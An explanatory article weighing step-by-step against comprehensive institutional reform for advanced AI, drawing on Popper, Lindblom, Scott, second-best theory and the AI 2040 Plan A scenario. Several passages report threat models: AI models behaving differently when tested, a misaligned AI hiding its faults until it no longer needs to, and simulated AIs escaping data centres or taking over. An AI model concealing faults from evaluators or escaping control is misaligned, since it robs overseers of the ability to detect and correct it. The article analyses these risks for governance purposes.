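# Piecemeal and comprehensive institutional reform in the transition to advanced AI

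## How the two strategies differ

Institutional reform is deliberate change to the laws, agencies and constitutional arrangements through which a society governs itself. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may require a great deal of it within years, and nobody yet knows which new rules will work. Governments could need rules for the safety of AI systems, for people whose jobs AI takes over, for the power AI gives to whoever controls it, and for relations between the countries competing to build it.

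*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to automation, while others expect employment and wages to fall substantially. A welfare system that relies on taxes from wages would survive the mild outcome but might not survive mass unemployment.

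Piecemeal and comprehensive reform are both long-standing responses to uncertainty. Piecemeal reform means changing one rule or institution at a time, watching the result, and revising before the next step. Comprehensive reform means changing many connected institutions according to an overall design, usually drawn up beforehand. Supporters of both want to avoid large mistakes but disagree about what causes them. Piecemeal reformers worry about untested grand designs, while comprehensive reformers worry about separate changes that do not fit together and come too late. A third approach is to build the capacity to act (expert staff, legal powers, access to information) and leave the main decisions for later. A fair way to compare these strategies is to ask which best preserves the ability to notice and correct mistakes while AI is moving fast.

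### AI in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their ability is usually measured by "time horizon", the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports these measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 METR warned that its set of tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. A harder set followed in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks of about one working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

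These are well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and the models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

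AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs, and people disagree about how far this has led to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, calls it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. A METR study from early November, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

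Part of this disagreement is about words, since an AI that doubles the speed of research is still a long way from one that needs no human researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with one of two models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on one task. On either reading, lawmakers have less time between one generation of models and the next.

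### Four choices behind two words

The words "piecemeal" and "comprehensive" each run together several choices that a reformer can make separately.

Scope is how much a reform changes, from one rule to the whole system. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that effective regulation will depend less on a single exhaustive statute than on linked instruments such as evaluation standards, reporting duties and reviews. Speed is how fast the changes take effect, gradually or all at once. "Shock therapy", the nickname for rapid market reform after communism, refers to speed.

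One difference between the strategies is whether reformers decide what they are building beforehand or along the way. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues for deciding early, because reacting to problems as they come up would fail even if there were time for it. Reformers would still need to know what they were aiming for.

Reversibility is how easily and quickly the people affected by a change can undo it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) focuses on reversibility and recommends that governments treat new regulation as provisional and let institutions adapt the rules to the effects they observe. A government could follow that advice and still ignore the advice about scope, for example by passing an exhaustive statute with an expiry date. It could also pass a single narrow rule that is nearly impossible to repeal.

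The definition of piecemeal reform comes close to settling all four choices: such reform is narrow, gradual, open to redesign along the way, and meant to be easy to revise. The definition of comprehensive reform settles only the scope and, usually, the timing of design. Comprehensive reform need not be sudden or irreversible, though some revolutions have been both.

Four cases show how widely the choices differ: Poland's move to a market economy in 1990, China's economic reforms of the 1980s, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents a scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) from 2030 to 2040.

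| Case | Scope | Speed | Timing of design | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1990 | Most of the economy: prices, trade, currency, state budget | Most measures at once; privatisation over years | Beforehand, within a few months | Low: a later parliament could amend the laws but not cheaply rebuild central planning |
| China, 1980s | One sector or region at a time | Gradual | Mostly along the way | High while a trial stayed local, lower once it spread |
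| EU AI Act | One technology, in nearly every sector | In stages, over several years | Beforehand, with powers to update some lists later | Middling: easier for guidelines, slow for the core text |
| AI 2040 | AI research, chips, economic growth, finally parts of government | Gradual, over more than a decade | Beforehand | High by intention in the early years, doubtful after the last step |

Poland's reforms and AI 2040 both count as comprehensive, but the Polish government introduced most of its programme at once, while the governments in AI 2040 raise a ceiling on AI capabilities in steps through the 2030s. China's reforms resemble AI 2040 in speed but in little else. The AI Act is hard to classify. It is only one statute in comparison with a country's whole legal system, but it looks comprehensive next to the American practice of regulating AI sector by sector. *Future Trends in Global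 AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) draws this second contrast.

The bottom right-hand cell needs explanation. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote AI 2040, lists reversibility among the plan's four founding principles. But as Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, governments around 2040 give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, once they are very sure that those AIs reliably want what people want. This is meant to keep such weapons from any leader who would misuse them, but leaders with good reasons to take them back could not easily do so either.

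The choices are separate but depend on each other. Schiff, who sorts AI governance along five dimensions, including adaptive versus enduring rules and broad versus targeted scope, similarly cautions that some combinations are more feasible than others. Scope and speed together affect how much anyone can learn from a reform. If a government changes ten rules on one day and unemployment rises, it will struggle to tell which rule is responsible. Changing only one rule makes the cause clearer, provided that the rule does anything useful on its own.

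### The feedback cycle

All four choices matter here mainly through their effect on the feedback cycle: the time needed to notice a fault in a rule, decide what to do, and put the change into effect. As a sum,

T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(change).

A bad rule does harm throughout T, so the longest of the three stretches deserves the most attention. A parliament gains little from learning to pass amendments within a week if its regulators need three years to find out that a rule has failed.

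Some governments decide which requirements apply to an AI model based on how much computing power was used to train it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. To fix the rule, officials have to notice that capable models fall below the threshold, agree on a better measure, and amend the law. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

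If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) during a feedback cycle of T months. That is about 3 for a six-month cycle and about 100 for a two-year cycle. Because the growth is exponential, halving the cycle from two years to one reduces the growth from about a hundredfold to about tenfold. Task length is a crude stand-in for what a regulator cares about, and the trend may not hold.

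With AI, noticing problems may be the hardest part. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Kokotajlo says in Rodriguez and Cox that an AI with the wrong goals and a good understanding of its situation might hide the fault until it no longer needed to, leaving developers without reliable, fast feedback on some of the worst failures. If this is right, a piecemeal reformer who watches the result of a small step would see nothing wrong, and a comprehensive reformer would have no trustworthy evidence against which to check the design.

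A short feedback cycle is also of limited value to people who cannot use it. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Outside evaluators see part of it, with a delay. METR, which had access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic, made its observations on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November. So the people best placed to notice a fault are often not the people who decide, and the people it harms may be in neither group. An autocrat who governs by decree has a very short feedback cycle, but this does not help citizens whose complaints never reach him. That is why the definition of reversibility refers to the people a change affects and not to the convenience of the people who make it.

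Some changes outlast the rule that allowed them. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, even if a government later withdraws permission for such releases. Kokotajlo gives a less obvious case in Rodriguez and Cox, in which countries agree to hold back the most dangerous AI research while the world's computing power keeps growing. If the agreement broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and would run faster than if nobody had paused, so ending the agreement would not restore the earlier situation. Kokotajlo's remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal, which gives some idea of how drastic a full reversal can be.

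Lock-in, at the far end of this scale, is a state of affairs that has become impossible or prohibitively difficult to change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an extreme form, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. On their account, this could happen without an initial disaster if people handed over more and more decisions to AI systems, perhaps for a good reason each time, until they could no longer take them back. Small steps can therefore also lead to lock-in. Lock-in is not always bad, however. Many constitutions entrench basic rights so that a temporary majority cannot remove them.

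Does the law have to move as fast as AI, then? Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason to think not. They compare the capabilities of AI with society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the comparison is only shorthand, but they observe that the gap can widen while safeguards still have an adequate margin, and can stay constant in an arrangement that is already unsafe. For the feedback cycle, the matching condition is that it closes in time:

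T < time until the damage becomes permanent.

A clumsy reporting form can wait two years to be fixed, but even two weeks may be too long to fix a rule that lets an AI developer release something nobody can take back.

Any proposal for reform, whatever its label, therefore has to answer three questions:

1. How long does it take to notice a fault, decide on a remedy and put it into effect, and is that soon enough to prevent permanent damage?
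2. Who can start that process, and who can block it?
3. When the correction arrives, what can people still undo?

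## The case for changing institutions step by step

The best-known argument for piecemeal reform comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote during the Second World War as an attack on fascism and communism. It describes two ways of reforming a society. "Utopian engineers" draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and only then decide what to do. "Piecemeal engineers" look for the worst evils people suffer now and try to reduce them by changing one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts. They may have an ideal society in mind, but their method doesn't require one. Popper argues against rebuilding a whole society, which is much more than most comprehensive reformers want today, so an important question is how much of his argument also applies to them.

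### Popper's argument

The argument for changing institutions step by step is that nobody can calculate what a sweeping change will do, because knowledge of society comes from experience and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding one. Popper argues that engineers can plan whole factories in advance only because they have learned from earlier engineers' mistakes. A new machine contains many small improvements to older ones, and few manufacturers would put an engine into production from a drawing without first building a model. Large plans can therefore work, but only within the range of what people have already tried.

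Could a government get the missing experience by making a sweeping change and seeing what happens? Popper takes this up in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on the text, gives the core of his reply: when planners change everything together, they cannot attribute the results to particular measures. Suppose ten reforms take effect in the same year and national income falls by 3 per cent. In the simplest case the fall is the sum of ten separate effects,

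−3 = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀,

which is one equation with ten unknowns. Any mixture of good and bad reforms that adds up to −3 fits the evidence equally well, and the sum leaves out the effects that the reforms have on each other. A single reform leaves one unknown, plus whatever else happened that year.

Popper also argues that a small social experiment can be realistic. A new tax or type of life insurance affects real people under ordinary conditions, and a government can study the result without remodelling the rest of society. He agrees that a socialist village cut off from the rest of the country would teach little, but he attributes this to its isolation rather than its size.

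Popper also expects comprehensive reform to end in dictatorship. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and causes hardship for many people, so those in charge need enough power to carry on over their objections. Even a well-meaning dictator will not hear which measures are failing from people who are afraid to complain. A Utopian engineer is in an even worse position, because he has to ignore complaints about the upheaval and cannot shut out the unreasonable ones without losing the reasonable ones too. As the sacrifices mount, more influential people depend on the plan's success, and it becomes harder for anyone to admit that it was wrong. The work will probably also outlast the people who began it, and if their successors want a different society, the hardship may have been for nothing.

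Popper's example is Soviet Russia, where the government noticed the mistake of "war communism" only after the economy had broken down. Lenin's New Economic Policy then brought back money, markets and, for a time, private enterprise. Popper regards this as piecemeal reform in all but name.

The two halves of Popper's argument can be judged separately. His point about knowledge applies to any government that makes many changes at once, including an elected one, but his point about power applies only where reformers can override the people who object. Poland's voters, for example, removed the parties behind the 1990 reforms within a few years. Popper seems to have seen the difference, since according to Knowt he thought a democracy defending itself against attack could take broad measures without suppressing criticism. This concession matters for AI because people who want sweeping reform usually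 argue that there is an emergency.

Popper defined democracy as government that people can get rid of without bloodshed (quoted in Cornelissen 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). His definition suggests judging a sweeping reform by whether voters can still dismiss the people who made it and whether the next government can still change it.

### Limited comparison and local knowledge

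Popper was mainly concerned with what governments can learn after they act, while the political scientist Charles Lindblom was concerned with how much they can work out beforehand. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, decide how much of one he would give up for another, and then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets. Or he could aim to keep prices level, bear in mind one or two other goals, and compare a few policies he already knows something about.

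Lindblom calls comprehensive analysis the "root" method and step-by-step change the "branch" method. According to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, officials who use the branch method usually consider only policies that differ slightly from the one in force. This leaves them far fewer options to compare. If a policy has ten parts and each part has three possible settings, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible versions. An official who changes one part at a time has to compare only 20 alternatives with the present version.

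Lindblom considered this a legitimate method of analysis. Officials know roughly how the present policy works, so they need to predict only what a small change would alter. They expect to be partly wrong and to return to the problem. They also rely on other agencies and interest groups to speak up for the values they have ignored, which works less well for people whom no such group represents.

Computers could now go through all 59,049 versions in a moment, and advanced AI could do far more. But the root method also requires someone to find out what people value and to predict the effects of untried policies, and faster computing does neither. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's criticism of exhaustive analysis from his case for small steps, and finds that the criticism has held up well. That does not settle whether small steps work. Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist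 who replied to Lindblom in 1964, thought that they suit a government only if its present policies are broadly satisfactory and its problems and tools are not changing much. AI does not obviously meet any of these conditions, and in many areas there is hardly a present policy to depart from.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott adds that central planners lack knowledge that other people already have. In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began to replace mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easier to count, manage and sell. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety of species that kept the soil fertile. The fault took about a century to become plain, so even a small, careful trial would have looked like a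 success for decades.

Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge gained by doing something, such as a farmer's feel for a particular field. Planners tend to leave it out because it does not fit into their tables. Alexander (2024) gives a Soviet example in *The Open Society as an Enemy*. Planners judged factories by how much raw material they used, and by 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was complaining that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. Buyers could have told the planners about these problems, but the plan gave the planners no reason to ask them.

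Scott's advice is close to Popper's. He recommends taking small steps, preferring changes that people can undo, and expecting surprises. He accepts some simplification, since no state could track an epidemic without standard records. An AI regulator would likewise need reports in a common format, even though these would leave out some of what engineers and users know. In his account, the worst disasters combined a simplified picture of society with great confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a public too weak to resist. His argument, like Popper's about power, is therefore a weaker objection to comprehensive reform in a country where the public can resist.

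### Objections to small steps

Alexander accepts much of Popper's case against Utopian planning but thinks Popper offers a false choice between tackling one problem at a time and rebuilding everything. Alexander borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which every possible set of policies is a point on a landscape and the point's height is how well society does under those policies. A reformer who only ever steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, a local optimum. There may be a far higher peak across the valley, but reaching it means first making society worse off.

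Reforms that depend on each other create such valleys. Suppose a country is deciding whether to require AI developers to report accidents and whether to hire inspectors to investigate them. The invented scores below show how well each combination would work.

| | No inspectors | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 5 | 4 |
| Duty to report | 4 | 9 |

A duty to report produces only paperwork if nobody reads the reports, and inspectors have little to go on without reports. A reformer who tried each change separately would find that both made things worse, and would drop both. The country would then miss the best option, which is to make both changes together, even though the trials were well run and their results accurate.

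Popper can reply that reformers may treat the two changes as one reform. His unit of change is the institution, and a health insurance scheme already has many parts that depend on each other. According to Knowt's notes, he allowed that a piecemeal reform may go as far as a new constitution. But reformers then have to know in advance which changes belong together. Ten rules contain 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. No government can try them all, so it needs some theory of how the parts fit together, which amounts to a small blueprint.

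Alexander recommends "multifaceted social engineering", which means planning for a set of connected problems together while leaving the rest of society alone. The examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the social reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both governments had a vision of the society they wanted but did not plan every detail, and both had enthusiastic public support after a long crisis.

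Alexander admits that things may get worse before they get better. This is a problem because a good plan in its difficult early stage can look just like a bad one. Supporters will ask for patience in both cases, and Popper expected planners in this position to stop listening. A government could partly protect itself by announcing beforehand how much worse it expects things to get, for how long, and what result would make it abandon the plan.

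Popper counts some large reforms as piecemeal, and says that what distinguishes piecemeal reformers is that they are cautious and prepared for surprises. This makes it easy to call a reform piecemeal if it succeeds and Utopian if it fails. Popper comes close to doing so when he says that the piecemeal method is the only one that has ever really improved matters, even in Russia. It would be fairer to classify a reform before anyone knows how it turned out, by asking whether the reformers said what would count as failure and kept the means to reverse it, a test that some large reforms would pass and some small ones would fail.

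Another objection is that governments and citizens may be too ignorant to learn from trials. To judge whether a rule worked, people need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Most voters also know little about the details of policy. But a comprehensive designer needs more knowledge than someone testing a single rule, so ignorance counts at least as much against comprehensive reform. Popper also doesn't require citizens to understand policy in detail. People who are suffering can tell that they are, even if they cannot explain why, and they can vote against the government. The government then learns that something is wrong, but not what.

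Popper tells reformers to start with the worst evils that people suffer now, since these are easier to agree on than an ideal. The advice works for a welfare office whose software wrongly refuses claims. It helps much less with an AI catastrophe that has no victims yet, because reformers must rely on forecasts, and people disagree about those almost as much as about ideals. Cornelissen argues more generally that Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that his scientific method can help people choose means but not ends. Reformers who disagree about whether unemployment or the power of AI companies is the more urgent problem cannot settle the matter by experiment.

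### Step-by-step proposals for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a modern case for small steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work and hospitals, for example, need good evidence before they trust a new tool with patients. On this view, society will have time to notice most problems and deal with them.

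Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can give trustworthy probabilities for AI catastrophes, so they oppose basing policy on one forecast. For example, a government might restrict advanced AI to a few licensed developers because it expects superintelligence soon. If the forecast is wrong, the policy will have concentrated power in a few companies and made everyone depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. This could include stronger cyber defences, better accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. Such measures would be useful under most forecasts, including some that they reject.

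Their argument depends heavily on how fast AI advances, as they have acknowledged. In a November 2025 essay written with members of Kokotajlo's team, they agreed that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into wide use soon. Both groups also agreed that governments should get better at tracking AI progress, but they still disagreed about how likely such an arrival was.

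The rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about adoption. AI laboratories are a harder case for them. A laboratory can use its own new model as soon as it is ready, without needing approval from an outside body such as a hospital board, and its work is building better models. AI could therefore speed up its own development while most of the economy was still adapting to earlier versions. Resilience would still help with harms that start small and spread, but would do little about damage that is permanent the first time it happens.

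Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps* (2024) assumes that technology moves fast and international negotiation slowly, and concludes that only narrow rules are likely to arrive in time. The author, a former South Korean delegate to the United Nations (UN) talks on cybersecurity, compares two efforts. The UN began discussing general rules for how states behave online in 1998 but took until 2015 to establish that international law applies there. The talks failed to reach agreement in 2017 and then split into two rival groups. A UN body that had long set standards for things like seat belts took up vehicle cybersecurity in 2018 and approved binding rules in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted them, and the rules later covered motorcycles and scooters. The author wants regulators to make similar "minimum viable progress" on AI by updating the existing rules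 in each field.

The comparison is a little unfair to the general talks, since carmakers want common standards and rival armies do not. The vehicle rules also came quickly because the organisation, its experts and its procedures already existed. No equivalent body with decades of experience exists for general-purpose AI models. Even two years is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that there may be very little time to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build it and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. Other proposals would have governments build AGI through a secret national programme like the Manhattan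 Project, or through an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Under Bostrom's proposal, governments would set safety rules, strengthen the way the companies are run, and reduce the risk that a state seizes them. Countries could add treaties where they were able to agree on them.

Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it practical, especially if AGI is close, because it adapts company law, contracts and stock markets that already work. He prefers this partly because there may be no time to build new institutions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor favour gradual change because they think there is time for it.

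Popper's remark about engineers supports Bostrom up to a point, since company law grew out of many past mistakes. But Popper added that such experience is a guide only for the range of cases it covers, and no company has ever owned something as powerful as AGI might be. The proposal is also harder to reverse than its modest legal changes suggest. People will not invest unless they trust governments to respect their shares. A later government that decided private ownership of AGI was a mistake would have to break that trust with shareholders around the world, including foreign governments.

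## The case for designing the whole system in advance

Under Bostrom's proposal, shareholders around the world would own part of AGI before anyone had settled what later governments might need to do about it. Supporters of comprehensive reform see this as part of a wider problem, in which the parts of a system affect one another and a modest early change can spoil later changes that are needed. They add that governments tend to make large reforms in a crisis, when they have no time to draw up a plan and must use an existing one.

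### Reforms that depend on each other

Two reforms are complementary if each makes the other more useful. Take the duty to report AI accidents and the inspectors who investigate them. Let V(a, b) stand for how well a society does, where a is 1 if companies have to report and 0 if they don't, and b is 1 if the government hires inspectors and 0 if it doesn't. The reforms are complementary if

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

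The left side is the gain from reports when there are inspectors to read them, and the right side is the gain when there are none. Small steps can still work if reports do some good without inspectors, because a government can start with the reports and hire the inspectors later. Small steps fail only when the right side is negative, meaning that reports without inspectors make things worse.

An ideally efficient economy would meet certain conditions, such as every price being equal to the full cost of producing one more unit. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, showed that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, it is in general no longer best to meet the others. A government that makes one more market meet these conditions may therefore leave people worse off.

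An example with invented numbers shows how. One company sells all access to a powerful AI model, and at a price of P it sells Q = 100 − P units. Each unit costs 20 to supply and also does 50 worth of harm to outsiders, for instance through fraud, which the company does not have to pay for. This market has two faults. The monopoly keeps sales low so that it can charge more, while the unpaid harm makes each sale look cheaper than it really is. The net benefit to society is what the units are worth to customers, minus the cost of supply and the harm:

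W = (100Q − Q²/2) − 20Q − 50Q = 30Q − Q²/2.

This is highest at 30 units. Left alone, the company maximises its own profit, (100 − Q)Q − 20Q, and sells 40.

| What the government does | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 400 |
| Breaks up the monopoly | 80 | −800 |
| Charges the company 50 per unit for the harm | 15 | 337.5 |
| Both | 30 | 450 |

Competition alone lowers the price to 20, which doubles both sales and the harm they cause. The charge would be exactly right in a competitive market, but a monopoly already restricts sales, and the charge leads it to cut them too far. Either reform alone makes society worse off, but the two together make it better off.

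Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that rules which are right for a whole economy can do harm when a government applies them to only part of it. This supports comprehensive reform less than it seems to. If breaking up the company is politically impossible, the best charge is 20, which brings sales to 30 and the net benefit to 450, as high as with both reforms. A regulator who started at zero and raised the charge gradually, watching the results, would find this level, while one who took the figure of 50 from the ideal design would overshoot. So the theorem is mainly a warning against carrying out only parts of an ideal design, and parliaments and treaty negotiators seldom pass a design whole.

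### A plan ready for the crisis

Milton Friedman gave a political reason for designing institutions early. In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thought economists should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until they become politically possible. Astral Codex Ten applies this argument to AI and asks opponents of comprehensive plans what they expect a government to do instead once everyone can see there is a crisis.

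Friedman's argument is about which plan gets adopted, and a bad plan can be available as easily as a good one. It also assumes that the crisis leaves time to act. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players take the parts of presidents, company heads and AIs, usually starting a few months before AI can do AI research by itself. Kokotajlo says in his 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that leaders in these exercises often let events run until some incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then suddenly cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already agreed in principle on something like the project's own plan, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence, since the team designed the exercises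 and one player decides whether the AIs are hostile, but it suggests that having a plan ready is of little use if the crisis that makes it popular is also the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Rodriguez points out that governments built up arms control over about 40 years, piece by piece, in response to particular crises, and asks why AI should need a blueprint. Kokotajlo replies that if people succeed, it will probably be by muddling through, but that their chances depend on how well they have thought through the possibilities. He compares this to war, which never goes according to plan but which nobody wins without planning. On this view, a government could get much of the value of a plan from preparing it, even if it never carried the plan out.

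### AI 2040: Plan A

The fullest attempt to design the transition to advanced AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

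In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the next year the new president offers China a deal. Chinese leaders have their own fears about losing control of AI, and they are behind in the race, so an enforced tie suits them. Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement is meant to be safe for each country to sign even if it expects the other to cheat.

The two governments begin with the chips that AI runs on. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments order the chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Chips already in use are harder to find, but most sit in enormous data centres that are difficult to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that inspectors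 could find 98.5 per cent of these chips.

Owners then move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. AI development stops for about six months while engineers install the monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If governments wanted the deal before the equipment existed, inspectors could check that the machines were switched off, though this would be very disruptive for everyone who uses them.

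Data centres that serve customers would keep their users' privacy, but those that train new models would have to publish their activity, including the training methods. Rival companies, academics and foreign governments could then spot a dangerous experiment almost at once. Publication would also let other companies catch up, which is meant to reduce the risk that one company or government gains overwhelming power.

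During the early 2030s both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Each regulates its own companies, with no world regulator. Even under the ceiling, the economy is expected to be growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and most people live on a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment to everyone. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

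In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities at about the level of the best human experts. They keep the AIs at this level under close guard and use large numbers of them to work out how to make more capable AI safe. Superintelligence follows around 2040, though the pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problem is still unsolved.

A fifty-year agreement to restrict AI development would be hard to sustain, because agreements of this kind tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors could also miss some chips. If China or the United States hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, the monitored data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones, but by one calculation a secret project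 could still reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and training methods keep improving, so the amount of hardware a secret project needs shrinks every year.

Sceptics often worry that a secret project would make the whole deal pointless. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that the leading companies, with far more computing power, could do it in a few months if nobody slowed them. The more dangerous a secret project seems, the more dangerous the present race must be. This is a good reply to people who would rather race, but it does not show that inspectors would find the secret project in time.

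Plan A is comprehensive in that its parts depend on one another. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that buying time, publishing research and spreading AI widely would be dangerous unless governments could also destroy the new data centres if the deal failed. Limits on computing power similarly depend on transparency. In some of the tabletop exercises, players limited computing power without seeing what anyone used it for, and they kept the limits so tight that safety research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this happened roughly twice.

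The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives, each of which they also illustrate with a short scenario.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| D, "default" | Lets companies race to superintelligence | None |
| C, "burn the lead" | Regulates, but only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months |
| B | Regulates in the same way and may also sabotage Chinese AI | A few months, or more if the sabotage works |
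| A | Slows down jointly with China under mutual inspection | About ten years |
| S, "shut it all down" | Agrees with China to create no new models | As long as the agreement lasts |

In the scenarios for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Plan A thus depends on a concession that its authors can easily imagine a president refusing. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. These figures imply only about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt such a plan and also avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

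The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, explains why the deal's political odds may be poor. It would give China access to American research and time for its companies to catch up, and these are the terms most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can check whether both sides are keeping to a deal, but they cannot decide how the two countries should share power.

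The plan is also less complete than it looks. It sets out in detail how governments would see what companies are doing, but governments would still have to improvise their response, arguing case by case about which research is too dangerous. Kokotajlo expects a lot of "yelling". He thinks the plan is most likely to fail because a regulator mistakenly approves a dangerous system, probably in the early years, when regulators have the least experience.

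### A draft treaty for a full halt

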